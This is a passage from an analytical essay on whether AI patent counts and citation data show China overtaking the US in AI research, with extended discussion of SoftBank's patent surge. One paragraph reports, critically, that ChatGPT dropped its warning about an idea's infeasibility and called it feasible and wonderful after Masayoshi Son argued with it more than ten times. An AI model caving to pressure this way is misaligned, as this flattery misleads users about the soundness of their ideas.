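where *F* is the number of citations to the other country's patents, *X* is the number of patents that country had granted before that year, and *D* and *Y* are the same figures for domestic patents. A result of 1 means that inventors cite foreign and domestic patents equally often, relative to how many there are. A lower result means that they favor domestic patents. Longer reference lists don't change *p* if they add foreign and domestic citations in proportion.

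Suppose Chinese patents make 100 citations to American patents and 20 to Chinese ones, when there are 5 million American patents and 500,000 Chinese ones. Then *p*, the number of citations per American patent divided by the number per Chinese patent, is 20 per million divided by 40 per million, or 0.5. Some years later, Chinese patents make 100 citations to each country's patents, and there are 7 million American patents and 5 million Chinese ones, so *p* is about 0.71. The American share of the citations has fallen from 83% to 50%, but *p* has risen because the number of Chinese patents grew tenfold while citations to them grew only fivefold.

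Two studies appear to conflict. Boeing and colleagues conclude that patent holders in China greatly reduced their dependence on foreign knowledge between 1985 and 2019, while Fang and colleagues find that cross-border citation has risen in both directions since about 2005. Both could be right if China's supply of domestic patents grew quickly enough. The studies also use different methods, and Boeing and colleagues cover all fields, not just AI.

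Fang and colleagues find that Chinese AI patents cite American patents more heavily than Chinese non-AI patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less heavily than American non-AI patents do. These differences are largest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and citation is more balanced in hardware. This pattern is better evidence of American influence than the 51.91% figure, because neither long citation lists nor the number of Chinese patents can easily explain it.

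The comparison between AI and non-AI patents is particularly robust. Both groups have the same American and Chinese patents available to cite in a given year, so *X* and *Y* cancel out, and the result depends only on whether AI patents have a higher ratio of foreign to domestic citations. Comparing China's *p* directly with America's is less reliable, because the result depends on which old patents the researchers include. Their American data go back to 1976, much further than their Chinese data. Including old American patents that few people still cite makes China look less reliant on the US than it is, and makes the US look more reliant on China.

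Stanford HAI reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American patents far less. This seems to be the opposite result, but both can be true because Stanford HAI's finding describes the raw number of citations. In the example with 100 patents in each country, A's patents cite B's 400 times and B's cite A's 100 times, although a fifth of each country's citations go abroad and both have the same *p*, 0.25.

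Now suppose B's inventors come to rely more on A and direct 40% of their citations to A's patents. They cite A's patents 200 times and their own 300 times, which raises their *p* to 0.67. A's patents still cite B's twice as often as the reverse because A's citation lists are much longer. If A is the US and B is China, Stanford HAI's statement and Fang and colleagues' result both hold.

This shows that the findings are compatible, but it doesn't show that list length fully explains the difference. Stanford HAI looks at citations to AI patents, whereas Fang and colleagues count citations to all patents, and the two assign patents to countries differently. Stanford HAI also gives no numbers for the cross-border flows. Given how the chart is labeled, someone may even have mixed up its two sides.

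Fang and colleagues may overstate China's reliance on American technology because they count patents by office, so their Chinese patents include foreign-owned ones. Microsoft, IBM and Google are among the ten largest holders of Chinese language-processing patents. When Microsoft patents an invention in China, it is likely to cite American work, including its own. Repeating the calculation with only Chinese-owned patents would show how much of the apparent reliance comes from American companies citing American patents.

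## Patent rankings compared with other evidence of who leads

Overseas filings and citations are still patent data and share many of the quirks of patent counts. A more direct test is to take organizations whose research standing is clear from other evidence and see where they rank as patent owners.

### The largest owners of generative AI patents

WIPO ranks the 25 largest owners of generative AI patent families published from 2014 to 2025. These are the top seven:

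| Owner | What it is | 2014–2023 | 2024–2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japanese telecoms and investment group | 7 | 2,978 | 2,985 |
| Tencent | Chinese internet company | 2,074 | 628 | 2,702 |
| Ping An | Chinese insurer | 1,564 | 676 | 2,240 |
| Baidu | Chinese search company | 1,234 | 668 | 1,902 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research organization | 607 | 789 | 1,396 |
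| State Grid | Chinese electricity utility | 291 | 853 | 1,144 |
| Alphabet | Google's parent company | 443 | 640 | 1,083 |

Over the last two years, State Grid ranked second to SoftBank. State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, another utility on the list, together hold 1,766 patent families, more than Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia combined (1,580).

WIPO's own history of the field gives most of the credit to other organizations. In its account, OpenAI's ChatGPT started the boom, and its o1 model made step-by-step reasoning prominent. OpenAI, Alphabet and Anthropic made it standard for one model to handle text, images and other media. Meta spread open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek showed that competitive reasoning could cost far less than people had assumed. Others built on these results or raced to match them, so these five companies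 count as research leaders.

Of those five companies, only Alphabet is among the top 25 patent owners. Sony is last on the list with 349 patent families, so Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek can't have more than that in WIPO's data. Neither can Moonshot, another Chinese AI laboratory missing from the list.

OpenAI had 35 patent filings worldwide as of late 2025, about one for every 85 of SoftBank's patent families. This count misses OpenAI's newest applications because of the 18-month publication delay, but even if WIPO had found only a tenth of the company's patents, the true number would be 350, barely enough for 25th place.

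The ranking has some relation to research, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are all on it and do serious work in AI. But it puts an electricity company above Alphabet and leaves out the company that started the boom, so an organization's position is weak evidence of its research standing.

### Why a leading laboratory may patent little

WIPO infers from OpenAI's small patent portfolio that the company relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. Both strategies make sense for a company that trains large models.

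China IPR notes that manufacturing know-how can be valuable because it stays secret. The same is true of methods for training a language model. Customers see a model's answers but not the data and training steps behind them, so a rival can't easily copy the method from the product. A patent would publish the method, and the patent owner would struggle to find out if a rival then used it on its own servers.

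OpenAI's few patents fit this explanation. They cover product features such as interfaces, image generation and text editing, which competitors can see anyway, rather than the basic design of its models.

Patent records also lag behind research. OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, and DeepSeek had released a competitive reasoning model by early 2025. If OpenAI had applied for a patent the day it released o1, the application would not have been published until about a year after DeepSeek's release, and a grant could have taken longer.

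Some laboratories have the opposite reason for not patenting. They give their work away, as Meta and DeepSeek do with their open-weight models, because they want other people to use it. A company can file for a patent before it publishes, but it has much less reason to own a patent on work it gives away.

These reasons apply in both countries. Patent counts miss much of the work of OpenAI and Anthropic, and they probably miss much of DeepSeek's too.

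### How SoftBank came first

WIPO attributes SoftBank's rise to a strategic turn toward AI. The group has built large computing platforms in Japan, helps lead the Stargate data center project in the US and is developing a Japanese language model, Sarashina, through a subsidiary. SoftBank, which has the most generative AI patents of any company, is also one of the largest financial backers of OpenAI, which has hardly any.

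SoftBank Group's *第43回定時株主総会* (2023), the transcript of its annual shareholders' meeting that June, includes an account, which WIPO doesn't mention, of how the company's founder, Masayoshi Son, took up inventing again. Son said he had wept for days the previous autumn over how little his career seemed to amount to, and had decided that he wanted to be an "architect" of humanity's future. In the roughly eight months since, he said, he had come up with 630 inventions, most of them about superhuman AI.

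Son would wake at three, four or five in the morning, write down an idea and send a photo of it to his office, where staff worked in three shifts and replied within five minutes. One patent firm couldn't keep up, so five were preparing applications in parallel. Son still planned to leave some inventions unpatented and build products from them, because publishing a patent application would reveal them to competitors.

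*'I am chatting with ChatGPT every day'* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Son used ChatGPT daily and tried out his ideas on it. In one late-night session, the chatbot told him that an idea would need an almost impossible amount of computing power. Son argued back more than ten times, until it called the idea feasible and wonderful. He was delighted to have won the argument, but persuading a chatbot is a much easier test of an idea than satisfying a patent examiner.

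Son told shareholders that most of the 630 were probably duds, although a few had surprised him. In *Masayoshi Son’s inventor complex*, Dunn (2023) wondered whether Son was mainly using ChatGPT for reassurance.

Son also asked his staff for ideas. In 2023, a ten-day contest for uses of generative AI offered 25 million yen in prizes and drew 52,000 entries. According to SoftBank's *AI Agents Will Create True Value as “Digital Labor”* (2025), its telecoms company had held nine contests by July 2025 and received more than 210,000 entries. The resulting projects included an AI agent that investigates traffic accidents and another that makes presentation slides. Both could be useful, but a company can think of such uses and apply to patent them without improving the underlying models.

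The rules of a later student contest allowed SoftBank to turn entries into patent applications. Entrants had to transfer their rights to the group, which could then file applications and add further examples to strengthen them (SoftBank, 2025). In return, the inventor would get a third of any net profit from licensing or selling the patent.

It is uncertain how much of this ended up in WIPO's data, but the timing fits. WIPO found that SoftBank filed virtually all its patent families in 2023 and that they were published in 2025. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so most of these date from the second half of 2023, just after the shareholders' meeting. Even if Son had patented all 630 of his ideas, they would make up only about a fifth of the 2,985 families. Staff ideas or ordinary research and development could account for much of the rest.

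Patent Integration, a Japanese patent data company, tracks a single class of Japanese patents, for business systems, in *5L050 業務システム技術 Patent Trends*. SoftBank Group filed 6 applications in this class in 2022, 1,217 in 2023 and 15,128 in 2024. Toyota, the next largest applicant over the six years covered, filed 172 in 2024. Total filings in the class more than tripled that year, but filings by applicants other than SoftBank rose only from 4,761 to 4,826.

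That class isn't limited to generative AI and may overlap with the families WIPO counted, so adding the two figures would be a mistake. Still, if a third of SoftBank's 2024 applications qualified as generative AI, that would be about 5,000, more than the roughly 4,380 families that inventors in the US published in 2025.

### One company's effect on a country's figures

Japan went from 398 generative AI families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025. That is growth of 210% a year, the fastest of any leading country and more than three times China's 64%. To see how much of this comes from SoftBank, subtract its 2,978 recent families, treating them all as published in 2025. Japan is left with 857, and the yearly growth rate becomes

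√(857 / 398) − 1 ≈ 47%

So without SoftBank's filings, Japan's patent count would have grown more slowly than China's. Inventors in China had about 76% of the patent families published worldwide in 2024 and 2025, and would have had about 80% without SoftBank's filings.

No single firm could explain China's total. Removing Tencent, the largest Chinese owner, would cut it by only about 3%, whereas removing SoftBank cuts Japan's 2025 total by 78%. Fifteen of the top 25 owners are Chinese, and together they hold 15,517 patent families. Inventors in China have produced more than 81,000 since 2014, so over 80% belong to owners outside the top 25.

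The SoftBank case shows that a country's filings can rise nearly tenfold in two years because of a decision to file more. China's patents are spread across thousands of owners, so a single founder's decision can't explain their number. But many of those owners could have decided to file more for similar reasons, such as the subsidies and promotion rules that rewarded patenting.

### Papers and models

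Highly cited papers and important models better match what people usually mean by research leadership, and the gap between the two countries is much smaller on both measures than on patents.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, reports that China had 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, when the US had 46. For 2025, the chapter counts 59 notable AI models from the US and 35 from China, a US lead of 1.7 to 1. Stanford HAI also found that China led the US by 6.2 to 1 in AI patents granted in 2024. If patents tracked research standing, China would be very unlikely to have six times as many patents as the US while trailing it on both other measures.

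The list of top papers has a big advantage over a patent count. It always has 100 places, so a country can't climb it by publishing thousands of ordinary papers. But it misses research that companies don't publish, which is a growing problem. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about how they trained several of their largest systems. All three are American, so the list probably understates the US position somewhat.

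Counting models avoids that problem, because a company can't hide a model it sells, even if it hides its training methods. But someone has to decide which models are notable, and the best model in the world counts the same as one that barely made the list. With a lead of 59 to 35, the gap between the best models could be large or nonexistent.

Neither measure supports the idea that Chinese AI research is weak. The number of Chinese papers in the top 100 rose by eight in three years, and DeepSeek changed what developers everywhere thought a reasoning model had to cost. Patents are poor evidence that China leads, but that doesn't show that China is far behind, as some critics of the patent counts imply.

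### What people use the counts to argue

Both sides of the argument over whether China has overtaken the US cite patent data. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in a 2024 headline that the country's AI patents were rising faster than the global average. In the US, similar figures serve as a warning. IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* notes that six of the ten largest patent owners are in China and concludes that the country is securing a "dominant position" in a critical technology. The ranking can't support that conclusion, because those six include an insurer, an electricity utility and a university, while OpenAI is far outside the top ten.

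IPWatchdog also mistakenly dates WIPO's count of 14,000 generative AI patent families to 2013 instead of 2023. Anyone calculating growth from the wrong date would get about 9% a year instead of 64%.

Sceptics prefer citations, though the most striking comparisons, such as Buntz's, tend to rest on the shakiest numbers.

WIPO is more careful than most of the press, but it also infers a lot from growth in filings. It writes that China's 64% annual growth reflects "sustained and intensifying research activity" and not just a head start in filing, yet in the same report it attributes Japan's far faster growth largely to one company. Filings could grow because of more research, more eagerness to patent, or both, and WIPO offers no evidence to separate these in China's case.

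Stanford HAI puts China ahead in publication volume, citations and patent grants, and the US ahead in higher-impact patents and notable models. This summary is fair to the data, but its heading begins "China leads in research", which is easy to quote on its own. Publication volume and patent grants measure output, and even total citations tend to rise when a country publishes more.

China IPR takes a more useful middle position, arguing that China's patent system is so large that even a small percentage of commercially relevant patents could amount to a lot of innovation. For example, China has six generative AI patent families for every American one, so if 50% of the American families were commercially relevant, China could match their number with only about 8% of its own.

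This argument works better for commerce than for research leadership. Many modest improvements can together make an industry more productive, but research leadership depends much more on a few exceptional results, such as OpenAI's o1. Even a very large number of patents on fault prediction would not equal one of those results.

China IPR also suggests that patents are often more useful for predicting future competition than for measuring current innovation, since they can be 20-year investments. That seems right when the owner has a business that can use them. WIPO links State Grid's filings to grid optimization, maintenance and planning, so they are a reasonable sign of where the utility will use AI. SoftBank's thousands of filings are harder to interpret, because the company collects ideas by the tens of thousands and can't plan to build most of them.
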